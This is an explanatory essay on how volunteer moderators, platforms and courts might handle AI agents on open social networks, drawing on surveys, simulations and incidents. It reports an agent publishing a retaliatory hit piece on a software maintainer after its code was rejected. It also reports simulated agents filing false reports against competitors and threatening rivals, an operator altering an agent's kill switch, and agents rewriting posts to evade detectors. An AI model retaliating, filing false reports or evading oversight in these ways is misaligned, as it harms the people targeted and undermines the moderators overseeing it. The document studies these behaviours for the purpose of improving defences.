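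A single account could pass for an eccentric news fan, but as a group the accounts shared several signs: they followed the bridge first, had odd profile descriptions, published posts that broke off mid-sentence, and had registered with disposable email addresses. The pattern was easier to see on Bluesky, where the bridge had gathered posts from many servers, and the research group Antibot4Navalny had already noticed it there. IFTAS and Antibot4Navalny shared their findings, and IFTAS sent out an advisory listing common usernames and other signs so that administrators could check their own servers.

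Anyone who compared servers could therefore see the violation. Nobody had to prove that AI had written the posts, because impersonation and coordinated spam break the rules whoever does them. Identifying the operator was harder. IFTAS thought the accounts might belong to a known Russian propaganda network and that a state had probably sponsored or approved the campaign.

Removing the accounts went badly. IFTAS had observed 571 of them by 25 October, more than 1,400 by mid-January and 2,500 by 17 April 2026. In January it stopped reporting accounts individually because doing so took too long. From then until April, it found about 12 new accounts a day. At ten minutes each, reporting them would be two hours of work every day for an organisation whose only full-time worker was unpaid. Some administrators refused to remove the accounts or never answered. IFTAS told a reader that a decentralised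 system would react "not very well" to such attacks. It estimated that 40% of the known accounts were still online and that only about 5% of servers had blocked the unmanaged servers where the accounts were thriving.

### The people doing the watching

The administrators who didn't answer may have been overworked. IFTAS's *2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Needs Assessment Report* (2026) covers 184 services with about seven million accounts and 290 moderators. There was roughly one moderator for every 3,500 active accounts, compared with one for every 1,200 the year before. IFTAS cautions that the change could partly reflect which services responded to the survey. Only 16.8% of the services had moderators on duty around the clock.

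One in five moderators reported trauma or burnout, about the same as in earlier years. Newcomers to moderation fell from 18.4% of respondents to 8.6%, so there may be fewer people to replace those who quit. Only 8% of services paid their moderators anything. Spam had become the problem respondents most wanted help with. IFTAS's *The 2026 Social Web Operations Survey is Open* (2026) reports that waves of automated spam and disinformation now take up more of operators' time than individual user reports.

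All this supports the premise that volunteers' attention does not grow to match the number of agents. It doesn't show that agents caused the shortage, since the survey closed in September 2025, before the events of 2026.

### Can cheap reading keep up with cheap writing?

Open-source maintainers have already found that AI makes writing easier without making review any faster. Moderators may face the same problem. A person reading 238 words a minute can read about 570 posts of 200 words each in eight hours, and a language model can write that many for very little money.

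A server could also use a language model to read posts. If checking a post cost a hundredth of a cent and each of Mastodon.ART's 3,654 monthly active members posted twice a day, checking every post would cost 73 cents a day, or about $267 a year. The server may spend more than the spammer because it has to check honest posts too, but it only needs to be able to afford its own checks. Trokhymovych and colleagues have also released their detector openly, so a server could run it without paying a vendor.

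If the model wrongly flags 1% of those 7,308 daily posts, moderators get 73 false alarms a day, which take more than an hour to review at one minute each. If it wrongly flags 5%, they get 365, which take about six hours. AI thus removes most of the work of reading posts, but moderators must still judge the ones it flags, unless the server lets the software decide too.

Bluesky offers the best data on how far automated labeling can go. Automated systems applied 95% of its 16.49 million labels in 2025, overwhelmingly for sexual content. Humans applied all of the more than 370,000 labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats, because these depend on context. Users upload about half a million posts with images or video a day, so even a 1% error rate could produce up to 5,000 mistakes daily.

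In October 2025 Bluesky began using software to find toxic, spammy or off-topic replies and hide them behind an extra click. Daily reports of antisocial behaviour fell by about 79%. Users probably had a better time, but the figure is a poor measure of the software's accuracy. People can't report what they don't see, so reports would also fall if the software hid many harmless replies. Hiding a reply by mistake is less serious than deleting it, though, because anyone can still click to read it.

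AI-assisted moderation works well for spam and nudity, but less is known about how well it judges manners, which make up much of a small community's character. A server for horror writers and a support group for bereaved parents would need different judgements of the same sentence. A language model could read each server's rules first, but someone would still have to check its judgements against the community's own.

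It also matters who controls the model. Bluesky sends every uploaded image and video to an outside company, Hive, and turns the results into labels. IFTAS warns of "commercial capture", in which a few corporate services become the only practical way to handle the volume and gain power over networks that were supposed to have no centre. Some moderators distrust even nonprofit help, and one called services that scan for child abuse material "a data grab". York and McSherry (2026) recall in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that the Electronic Frontier Foundation called for highly transparent automated moderation six years earlier, as platforms adopted it during the pandemic.

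A detector that volunteers run avoids that dependence, but someone has to retrain it as language models improve. The operator of an AI agent can also download the detector and rewrite posts until they pass. A secret commercial model is harder to evade this way, but moderators have less ability to question its results.

### What public logs add, and what they expose

Bluesky publishes many moderation actions that other companies keep private. *Open or Blocked Skies?* (Sokoto, Badhuf et al., 2026) used these public records to study blocking among 34 million users. Users' own blocks outnumbered official takedowns by several orders of magnitude and affected the visibility of more than 90% of content. However, blocked accounts did not become less active or less popular. Without public records, outsiders would have had to rely on the company's own account of how moderation worked.

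Logs can also reveal penalties that Bluesky doesn't announce to the people affected. *Bluesky Shadowban*, a post by Agent Sky, which sells tools for gaining followers, analysed 57,566 labels from a single day in September 2026. It found that 83.5% of "needs-review" labels, which hide an account's replies from people who don't follow it, expired after exactly seven days. People who were wrongly labelled can use the logs to find out what happened to them, but spammers can also use them to learn which of their accounts Bluesky has caught and how long to wait for a label to expire.

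The same openness also harms people who need protection. Because blocks are public, a man who harasses a woman can find out that she has blocked him, and strangers can see whom she is avoiding. A public "probable agent" label wrongly applied to an autistic writer could still appear in other apps long after a moderator had corrected it. On Mastodon, only the server's staff can see reports and registration details, which protects members but means each administrator sees only part of the evidence. The disposable email addresses in the propaganda case, for instance, were a useful clue that no public log would have contained.

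A reasonable compromise is to publish rules, totals and the reasons for confirmed penalties, and to share unconfirmed suspicions only with moderators who can check them. IFTAS did something similar in January, when it let service owners request access to its database of suspect accounts. By April, with the network still growing, it had published a list.

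## Penalties that still work on agents

When moderators penalize a person for a confirmed violation, the penalty usually serves several purposes. Suppose a server suspends an illustrator for a week for insulting another member. She can't insult anyone there during that week, which is containment. She may learn that the server counts such a remark as an insult, and the fear of losing her account for good may deter her from repeating it. The suspension also shows other members that moderators enforce the rule.

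A penalty may do only some of these jobs when it is applied to an AI agent. Many agents start every session with no record of earlier ones, so a suspended agent may return a week later with no information about the suspension. Others save notes in files and read them at the start of each session. Both kinds have an operator who can remember the penalty but may not be paying attention.

| Purpose of the penalty | Agent without memory | Agent with memory | Operator |
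|---|---|---|---|
| Deter | No | Only if its notes mention the penalty and it acts on them | Yes, if the penalty costs more than the violation earns |
| Teach | Only until the session ends | Possibly, but it may record the wrong lesson | Yes, if they read the notice |
| Contain | Yes | Yes | Only if the penalty covers all their agents |
| Signal to others of the same kind | Only through rules they read each session | Yes, if they see it and keep a note | Yes, if the penalty is public |

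Containment is the only purpose that doesn't depend on the agent's memory, though it lasts only until the agent gets a new account.

### Limiting the damage

In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) proposes a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, much as editors maintain Wikipedia. Penalties rise from a warning to a rate limit, then a loss of privileges, and finally a ban. The protocol penalizes coordinated manipulation more heavily than poor content.

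These are Ostrom's graduated sanctions, but Johnson expects them to deter only agents with memory and operators who pay attention. The penalties can still contain other agents. The software has to enforce them, because an agent penalised in one round may have no record of it in the next. Agents and operators can also look up an agent's current standing, so an agent that checks before it acts can partly make up for its missing memory.

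A warning alone is a poor first step against an agent that won't retain it. Suppose an agent makes 200 unwanted posts a day, and moderators issue two warnings, a day apart, before restricting it a day later. The agent makes another 400 posts between the first warning and the restriction. A limit of two posts a day from the start would have allowed only four, and moderators could easily lift it if they were wrong. Johnson's protocol notifies operators at the higher steps, but an automatic notice at the first step would take almost no effort, and the operator is usually the one who can fix the agent.

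Johnson also separates broken agents from hostile ones. Random errors, such as duplicate submissions, suggest a software bug, while errors that consistently favour bad contributions suggest intent. A broken agent goes into quarantine, where its votes count for less and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue. The malfunction counts as an offence only if the operator fails to repair the agent in time. A hostile operator could make an agent's errors look random to get the milder treatment, but quarantine would still limit the damage.

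Nobody has yet shown that these graduated penalties work. Johnson simulated the protocol with 100 agents, and it was somewhat more precise than a majority vote in deciding what to accept (0.826 against 0.791 under moderate adversity). But the simulation never used the penalties, so the improvement came from other parts of the design, mainly keeping votes secret until everyone had voted.

### When agents report one another

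Volunteers could save time if agents reported one another's violations. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this in three simulated settings and found that it can go badly wrong.

In the first setting, agents wrote social media posts to promote products, and 64 simulated users voted for the posts they liked. In the second, chatbots competed in pairs to give the better answer to a user's request. In the third, agents fished a shared lake that started with 3,000 fish and closed for good if fewer than 100 remained. Each setting had written norms, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's terms and a United Nations code for fisheries.

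Each simulation ran for up to 15 rounds, and half the agents were bad. Agents could see their own last five rounds. Any agent could report another, and a removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the run.

Ye and Steinhardt made bad agents in two ways. They trained some language models further on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to marketing, chatbots or fishing. They prompted others to win at all costs. One version of this prompt also hinted at misusing reports, and another openly demanded it.

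The simplest rule removed every agent that anyone reported. In the marketing and chatbot settings, agents trained on bad advice or insecure code filed many false reports against competitors without being trained or told to, so the rule removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. Only bad agents mentioned in their written reasoning that reports could get rid of competitors, and a few of them tried to recruit other agents to file reports or threatened their rivals.

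In the fishing setting, the same models' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt's explanation is that a marketer gains from removing any competitor, whereas a fisher gains most from removing those who overfish. But agents told to win at all costs filed so many false reports that most of the fishers were gone within three rounds.

The threat of removal did not stop the bad agents from breaking the rules. The marketing agents' instructions warned that violations could lead to suspension, and the fishers' instructions mentioned losing their fishing rights. These warnings may have led some agents to break fewer rules, but there was no comparison group without the warnings.

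### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared the simplest rule, Naive, with four others. Under Checked, a small language model looks at the reported agent's recent actions, and the agent is removed only if the model confirms the violation. This catches many false reports, but an agent can keep filing them without penalty. Backfire removes the reporter if the check finds the report invalid, so an honest agent that makes one mistake is removed just as a habitual liar would be.

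The last two rules, RepVote and EscRepVote, give each agent a reputation as a reporter. In RepVote, an agent with *v* valid reports and *f* false ones has a reputation of

(2 + *v*) / (2 + 1 + *v* + *f*).

The 2 and the 1 are starting values that treat each new agent as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one, which gives it a reputation of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a running total for the accused agent, and the system checks the accused once the total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check, but an agent with a lower reputation has to report the same target again or have other agents report it too.

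An agent can exploit this by mixing true reports with false ones. EscRepVote therefore makes each false report count more than the last:

(2 + *v*) / (2 + 1 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*)).

Suppose an agent has filed three valid reports and three false ones, and *k* is 3. RepVote gives it a reputation of 5/9, or 0.56. Under EscRepVote, the false reports count as 3 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 18, so its reputation is 5/24, or 0.21. Two reports from such agents would start a check under RepVote, but it would take four under EscRepVote. If the agent continues to lie half the time, its reputation settles near 0.5 under RepVote but falls towards zero under EscRepVote.

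The three settings and four kinds of bad agent made 12 combinations. For each, Ye and Steinhardt scored how well a rule removed agents that broke norms while sparing those that didn't. A score of 1 means the rule did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better. The first three columns of figures are for the agents trained on bad advice or insecure code.

| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest of 12 scores | Times ranked first |
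|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 2 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 5 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, and in eight of them it used less computing for checks than Checked did. Backfire ranked first more often, but only when prompts encouraged agents to misuse reports, and with the trained chatbots it did worse than chance. EscRepVote is the safer choice because server operators rarely know what kind of attacker they will face.

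A server could apply the same idea to reports from human members by giving less weight to members who often file false ones. But Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker might fool the language model that checks reports. They also measured which agents each rule removed but didn't measure whether the remaining agents behaved better, so their scores are evidence about containment but not deterrence or teaching.

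The simulation's most important gap for open networks is that removed agents could not return under new names. It skipped them in later rounds, and Ye and Steinhardt left changing populations to future work. On an open network, an agent with a reputation of 0.21 could take a new name and start again at 0.67.

An operator with 100 new names could start checks on 100 competitors. If the checker wrongly confirmed 5% of false reports, five innocent agents would lose their accounts. If the starting reputation were lowered to 0.2, four newcomers would have to report the same target to start a check, but the operator could still start 25 checks. Ignoring newcomers' reports would prevent this until their accounts matured, but the server would also miss violations that honest newcomers noticed.

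### An agent that hit back

Penalties can also provoke retaliation, as fines seem to have done in Ostrom's experiments. In February 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer, which showed how little effort retaliation now takes.

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. He describes what happened in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). His project requires any new code to come with a human who can show that they understand it. When an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement, he closed the request, as was routine.

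The agent then researched Shambaugh's past contributions and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom". Shambaugh says the post presented invented details as fact. Willison (2026), an independent programmer and writer, reports that the agent linked to the post in the discussion of the rejected code and later published an apology.

The agent MJ Rathbun kept its memory in files, so in principle it could learn from a penalty. In a second post, it listed lessons from the rejection, including "Fight back" and the idea that research on a contributor's history could be used as a weapon. Its apology suggests that these lessons did not last, but a maintainer who rejects an agent's work can't count on the agent to record the right lesson.

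No outsider knows for certain whether the agent attacked on its own. The Shamblog's follow-up, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward*, reports that the operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. The operator denied ordering or reviewing the attack, but admitted usually answering the agent's questions about comments with replies such as "you respond, dont ask me". When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running for six days after the post appeared.

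Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted autonomously, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. Willison thought an agent could have done it alone, but noted that an operator could easily have told it to. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* called MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent".

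Ars Technica withdrew its article about the episode because an AI tool had made up quotations in it, as the site's *Editor's Note* (2026) explains. The withdrawal doesn't affect Shambaugh's own account or the posts he quoted from the agent's website. Whoever decided to write the attack, it reached the public within hours, and its author gave up very little to publish it.

TomWikiAssist's blog posts about Wikipedia's editors were also a kind of retaliation, but the block still kept the agent from replying on Wikipedia. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes its blog: "The talk page is silent now. I can't reply." A kill switch was less dependable because it relied on code that the operator controlled, whereas Wikipedia controlled the block. The switch stopped the agent once but failed the second time, and according to The Wikipedian, an editor found evidence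 that the operator had changed the code in between.

Nobody knows how common such attacks are. Matias (2026) expected agents to harass people more often, both accidentally and deliberately, and was still asking in November 2026 whether anyone was collecting examples. If only one in 1,000 rejected agents retaliated, a moderator who rejected ten a day would face an attack about every three months. Most attacks would do little harm, but a volunteer who has seen one may start letting doubtful cases through.

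Moderators can reduce this risk by announcing decisions in the team's name, citing a rule instead of judging the agent's motives, and directing appeals to a shared address. A public record also helps other communities. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down but asked GitHub not to delete its account, so that people could still see what had happened.

### Making the operator pay

Operators remember penalties and can change what their agents do, so they are usually the best target for deterrence. A server that knows who operates an agent can block all of that operator's agents. Public pressure also works on a company that cares about its reputation, as iLands' response to complaints about its emails showed.

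Courts can order much larger payments, but only from people or organisations. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that current law treats an AI system as property, with no duties or liability of its own. Someone therefore has to trace the agent to a person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that without a system for doing this in real time, no clearly identifiable person answers for harm the agent causes.

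Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system, including an operator, from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the law (AB 316), describes it in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) as a way to hold someone accountable when AI causes harm, and cites cases in which AI had encouraged children to harm themselves.

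AB 316 doesn't make an operator automatically liable. The California Civil Code still allows evidence about causation and whether the harm was foreseeable. If Shambaugh sued under California law, MJ Rathbun's operator couldn't avoid liability by saying the agent had acted alone, but could argue that nobody would have expected a coding agent to attack a maintainer. Shambaugh would also have to identify the operator, who came forward anonymously. *Acting with AI* (2026) nevertheless describes the law as an important move away from the idea that an AI's autonomy relieves people of responsibility.

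Operators' argument that they couldn't foresee the harm may weaken as more incidents come to light. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that, given the published cases of agents exceeding their instructions, an operator knows or ought to know that such harm can happen. An operator who now tells an agent to defend itself and never checks its posts would have a harder time claiming surprise than MJ Rathbun's operator did in February.

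Federal law in the United States is less settled. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reported that the administration preferred lawsuits to new AI rules, although the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts alone. It is also unclear whether to blame the company that built the model or the business that used it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, told Bloomberg that existing law could leave nobody liable if an agent did something that would be criminal for a person. He makes a fuller case for changing the law in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026).

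An operator may take reasonable care and still run an agent that harms someone. Negligence law generally asks whether the defendant was careful enough, and Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* questions whether that test is adequate when care can't remove the risk. A draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers responsible even if they had been careful. Another bill, by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would apply to developers who fail to reasonably limit their models' hacking skills. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a broader push for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users.

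Johnson writes that under Europe's AI Act, whoever deploys an AI system is responsible for its behaviour, however autonomous it is. That claim is probably too broad for the agents that trouble social networks. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) explains that the Act's detailed duties for providers and deployers apply to "high-risk" systems, and an agent that sells five-page game adventures is unlikely to count as high-risk.

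Even a strong liability law would do little to protect many of open networks' norms. Courts compensate people for harm such as lost money or a damaged reputation, so liability is better suited to fraud, defamation and break-ins. If forty agents each send a philosopher a polite email, he loses an hour of his day, but he would struggle to recover anything from their operators, and suing them would cost far more than the hour was worth.

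An operator could also put up money in advance. *The Agent Economy* (2026) considers three arrangements: the operator pays for all damage, every agent carries insurance, or the agent posts a cryptocurrency deposit that it can lose. It recommends starting with operator liability and gradually moving towards insurance and deposits, partly because operators who bear full liability will keep their agents under tight control. Tight control would help a network keep its norms.

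A deposit works even if the agent keeps no memory and nobody can find the operator, because the server already has the money. However, the agent may cause more damage than the deposit covers.

### Hosting companies and model providers

Companies that supply an agent's operator can often act faster than a court. A hosting company can switch off a rented server, and a model provider can close a customer's account. Their contracts normally allow this when a customer breaks the terms of service. The administrator of a small Mastodon server can complain to these companies but can't make them act.

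It is less clear whether AI companies would be liable if they did nothing. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) contrasts carriers such as phone companies, which aren't liable for what callers say, with publishers such as newspapers, which are liable for what they print. In June a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries because they expressed the company's own business activities. That reasoning fits a company that presents AI text as part of its own service better than one whose model a customer's agent uses to post under an invented name. A firm that only rents out the machine looks more like a carrier.

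A victim could also try to sue a developer over a defective product, or ask a court to take away profits the developer made unfairly at others' expense. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) discusses both approaches but notes that no established legal doctrine covers failures by autonomous agents. Taking away profits would recover little from a spam campaign that earned its operator $20.

Finding the company behind an agent can also take a long time. *Researchers say OpenAI agents were behind May hacking campaign targeting RubyGems* (Derek Johnson, 2026) reports that researchers traced a flood of malicious packages on a code-sharing site to OpenAI's agents, and that the company confirmed it. The flood was in May, and the report appeared in September. A penalty four months later can still deter a company, but it doesn't contain the agents in the meantime.

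Model providers have even less control when an operator uses several of them. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from different companies, so no single provider could see everything the agent was doing. If one provider had closed the account, the operator could have continued with another.

An operator who downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, doesn't need a provider. The developer can't switch off that copy, and if it runs on a home computer, there is no hosting company to complain to. Shambaugh notes that the software behind MJ Rathbun was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, and that no central company could shut the agents down.

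AB 316 applies to people who use AI as well as to those who develop it, so self-hosting an agent doesn't exempt its operator from the law. But a court can act only after someone has found the operator. The server receiving the agent's posts can block the account immediately, without knowing who runs it or which model it uses.

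## Whether AI agents learn and uphold norms

The argument that norms on open networks must erode assumes that agents do not adopt norms. A member can adopt a norm to different degrees. On a Mastodon server whose members describe their pictures for blind readers, a newcomer may add descriptions because the written rules ask for them. If the rules don't mention descriptions, she may start adding them because she notices that everyone else does. She may also remind people who forget, or give something up to defend the custom, for instance by no longer sharing the work of a popular artist who refuses to follow it. An agent that only follows written rules saves volunteers some trouble, but one that also corrected others, even when that meant giving something up, would be doing part of the volunteers' work.

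### Rules that agents can read

Agents can follow written rules, but whether they do depends a lot on where the rules appear. In the ScrapeBench test, Claude followed websites' rules far more often when its prompt included them in full. Moltbook is a larger example. Agents typically joined it through OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an agent at regular intervals. Each time, the agent downloaded a checklist from Moltbook's server and worked through it. Moltbook also gave general advice, such as to upvote good posts.

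*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) compared archived copies of Moltbook's instructions with 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. Agents carried out the steps on the checklist in those instructions but mostly ignored advice that wasn't on it. They left 97.3% of comments without an upvote. They also cast only 1,084 downvotes on all 6.7 million comments, although they could have used downvotes as NoSleep's members had, to hide comments that broke their forum's central rule.

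Zerhoudi and colleagues also credit a written limit with a drop in new agents' activity that probably had another cause. On 8 February, Moltbook restricted new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. The average new agent's first-day activity then fell by 88%, from about 33 actions to four. But nearly all of the fall was in comments, which dropped from about 29 per agent to fewer than one, far below the limit of 20. On 9 February, a large number of agents arrived that were configured to post a single kind of message and had no reason to comment.

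Sometimes an agent respects the purpose of a rule that nobody has spelled out to it. One of the emails Schneier published in September came from an agent that had read the application questions on 257 servers running Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit. Eight of the forms contained traps, such as asking bots to add 24 and 24, which a person would skip. The agent said it had applied to none of the servers, because answering would mean "pretending the question was aimed at me."

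The agent with the $4.75 wallet showed less restraint with sign-up forms, and reported that captchas had stopped it on four Mastodon servers. It complained that websites treated it exactly like a bot that hid what it was. When a reader suggested that a person might be posing as an AI, Schneier replied, "Possibly." Even if both emails are genuine, they can't show how common such restraint is, because agents that fill in the forms and lie have no reason to tell Schneier.

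### Customs that nobody has written down

Small communities leave many customs unwritten, and agents are much worse at learning those. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer agent with two established agents that were discussing difficult exam questions. The established agents had an arbitrary custom, such as including a certain symbol or writing "brimble" for "because". If the newcomer's message followed the custom, the established agents shared their reasoning, which helped the newcomer answer correctly. Otherwise they replied only "No response." People often punish bad manners similarly, by going quiet without saying why.

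Wynn and colleagues tested 48 such customs. A new agent with a record of its last ten discussions mostly failed to learn them, even when it ran on one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models. It did much better when a language model compared its draft with the established agents' messages and edited the draft to match. Results still varied widely with the model and the kind of custom.

The researchers then gave the established agents personal quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomer copied the quirks along with the custom, and the versions of the newcomer that followed the custom best also copied the most quirks. In one run the custom was to use a single symbol, but the newcomer concluded that it also had to use the word "side", the made-up word "velmish" and a second symbol.

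Putting the newcomer at a disadvantage for copying the quirks didn't help. It had to keep its answers under 200 words, and the quirks now included writing a sonnet before answering. For the strongest model, Gemma 4 31B, accuracy and success with the custom both fell by more than half. Children also copy pointless actions, but less often when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

The test may be harder than learning customs on a real server. Wynn and colleagues chose nonsense customs so that the models couldn't rely on their training, but most real customs aren't nonsense. A language model trained on thousands of condolence messages doesn't have to infer from silence that jokes are unwelcome in a support group. The result applies best to customs peculiar to one community. Communities could help agents by writing more of those customs down, though human newcomers would then have more to read.

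### The token-minting flood on Moltbook

Evidence about large numbers of agents comes mainly from Moltbook. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked 148,000 agents there from late January to the end of February 2026. In each of the 189 communities with at least 100 posts, software grouped similar posts, and a language model assessed whether ten typical posts from each group shared a clear norm. The model identified a clear norm in at least one group in 130 communities (68.8%).

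A recurring pattern isn't necessarily a norm, though. Animals in a dry landscape may all drink at the same pool because there is no other water. In *In Search of Machine Normativity*, Anagnou and Salge (2026) propose that a pattern is a norm only if members keep it going by rewarding or penalizing one another, and if similar groups could have settled on something else. Feng and colleagues' 68.8% shows only that posts were alike, and it includes near-identical posts that agents published to obtain cryptocurrency.

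Those posts came from MBC-20, a scheme that outside developers introduced. An agent claimed tokens by posting a short line of code that named the token and the amount, and a separate website read the posts and credited the agent. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) describes how the practice spread as operators configured their agents to take part. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports the same message posted 2,411 times under 136 names. On 9 February agents published about 356,000 posts claiming tokens, 96% of everything posted on Moltbook that day.

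Some agents objected to the flood of minting posts. Feng and colleagues found such posts in 47 of the 160 communities not devoted to cryptocurrency. Agents in 30 of those 47 discussed the flood, and in 21 of the 30 at least one agent complained. One wrote that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Agents in another 30 communities, which the flood hadn't reached, also complained.

The 70% figure overstates resistance because it leaves out the invaded communities where nobody mentioned the flood. Agents complained in 45% of all invaded communities. The researchers found 305 different complaints, compared with about 597,000 minting posts during the month. The real imbalance was probably smaller, because many of the minting posts were in communities meant for them and the researchers looked for complaints only in posts, not in comments.

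### Whether complaining changed anything

The complaints probably reached few of the agents they were about. According to Ayan, 64% of the agents that posted on Moltbook published only minting posts and similar transactions, 33% published only ordinary text, and fewer than 4% did both. An agent configured to claim tokens had no need to read the complaints. Low scores did little to deter minters either, because they were posting to get tokens. *Agents in the Wild* found that posts about cryptocurrency scored 34 on average, compared with 96 for other posts.

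On 14 February, Moltbook's operators added an instruction not to post cryptocurrency promotion in the site's largest community, called general. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that such posts then fell there by 83%, from 24,055 a day to 4,167. But their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. These figures imply that all other posts fell by about 79%, although no new rule applied to them. Most of the drop in promotion was therefore part of a wider decline in posting.

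The share of cryptocurrency posts had fallen to 15.1% in the week before 25 February. Moltbook then introduced a maths puzzle for new posts and relaxed its advice about following other agents, and the share rose to 53.1%. Ayan found that, across the whole site, minting levelled off after mid-February and ordinary posts were about as frequent as minting posts by March. The timing doesn't show that complaints led to the instruction of 14 February, or that either ended the flood.

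Warnings about risky advice are another possible sign that agents uphold norms. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, searched 39,026 early posts for words such as "run", "must" and "how to", and classed 18.4% as likely to prompt action. Replies to these posts were more likely to urge caution than replies to other posts. This is mildly encouraging, but the method would also count harmless phrases such as "you must read this poem" as risky instructions. Manik and Wang also could not tell whether any agent followed the advice, or whether a warning stopped one from doing so.

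People may have written some of the complaints and warnings, since access keys let them post as agents, as Li notes. Huamani (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that some people appeared to be role-playing as AI. An owner annoyed by the flood could also have told an agent to complain.

It is also unclear how many separate owners are behind the complaints. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that nearly every X account linked to a Moltbook agent was linked to only one, whereas Wiz had counted an average of 88 registered agents per owner. However, 71% of those X accounts had neither a picture nor a description, so some owners may have opened several accounts.

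### Paying to enforce a norm

An agent gives up almost nothing by posting a complaint, so complaints are weak evidence that agents would make sacrifices for a norm. Laboratory games can test more directly whether they would. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, language models drew on a shared resource, and smaller models used it up despite good intentions. GovSim didn't let the models give up some of their own gains to penalize one another.

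*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added that option to a public goods game. Each of seven agents received 20 tokens per round and could keep them or put them in a common pool. The pool grew by 60% and was then shared equally, regardless of who had contributed. If all seven gave everything, each received 32 tokens. But when all seven shared the pool, each token returned only 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it, so each agent did better by giving nothing.

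Before each round, agents chose between a group with no penalties and a group whose members could reward or punish one another. An agent could spend one token to give another agent a token or to take three away from it. The table compares some of the models with people who played a similar game in an earlier experiment. Free-riders are agents that gave five tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Free-riders | Punishments per reward |
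|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | near zero by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

The last three are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem before answering. They cooperated less than the older kind, and o1-mini's stated reason for giving nothing was that it "allows me to maximize my own payoff". Developers have since replaced all these models, and o1-preview played only once, so the figures are a poor guide to how today's agents would behave. But they show that better reasoning doesn't automatically make a model more cooperative. The prompts also named the game, which textbooks discuss at length, so a model may have been repeating the textbook answer.

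All the models preferred rewards to punishments, while people preferred punishments. Rewards can encourage members who want to belong, but they would do little against an operator who earns money from spam.

Other models have punished too much. Anagnou and Salge describe a game by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents decided how much to give one another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents used costly punishment sparingly and scored somewhat higher with it, while Gemini 1.5 Flash agents used it too much and lost resources, as some of Ostrom's players had. In another experiment, Horiguchi and colleagues prompted agents to be very bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, nearly all the agents cheated and then punished those who had punished cheating.

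On an open network, agents would deal with people as well as with one another. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes a public goods game played by three people and a program, which was set to always contribute, to match the others or to free-ride. The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was an AI and others that it was human. People's contributions depended on what the group did and not on the label, although the researchers had expected the AI label to reduce cooperation. Players saw only anonymous group totals, so they couldn't single anyone out. If the same holds on a network, labelling agents won't by itself stop them from influencing what people regard as normal.

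### Many copies of one model

Human newcomers usually misbehave for separate reasons, but thousands of agents may run on the same model and make the same mistake. Suppose a server has 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of breaking a norm on a given day. If they act independently, moderators deal with about ten violations a day and hardly ever more than 20. If they always act alike, the server goes 99 days on average without a violation and then has 1,000 in a single day. Both cases average ten violations a day over the long run, but a few volunteers could manage only the first.

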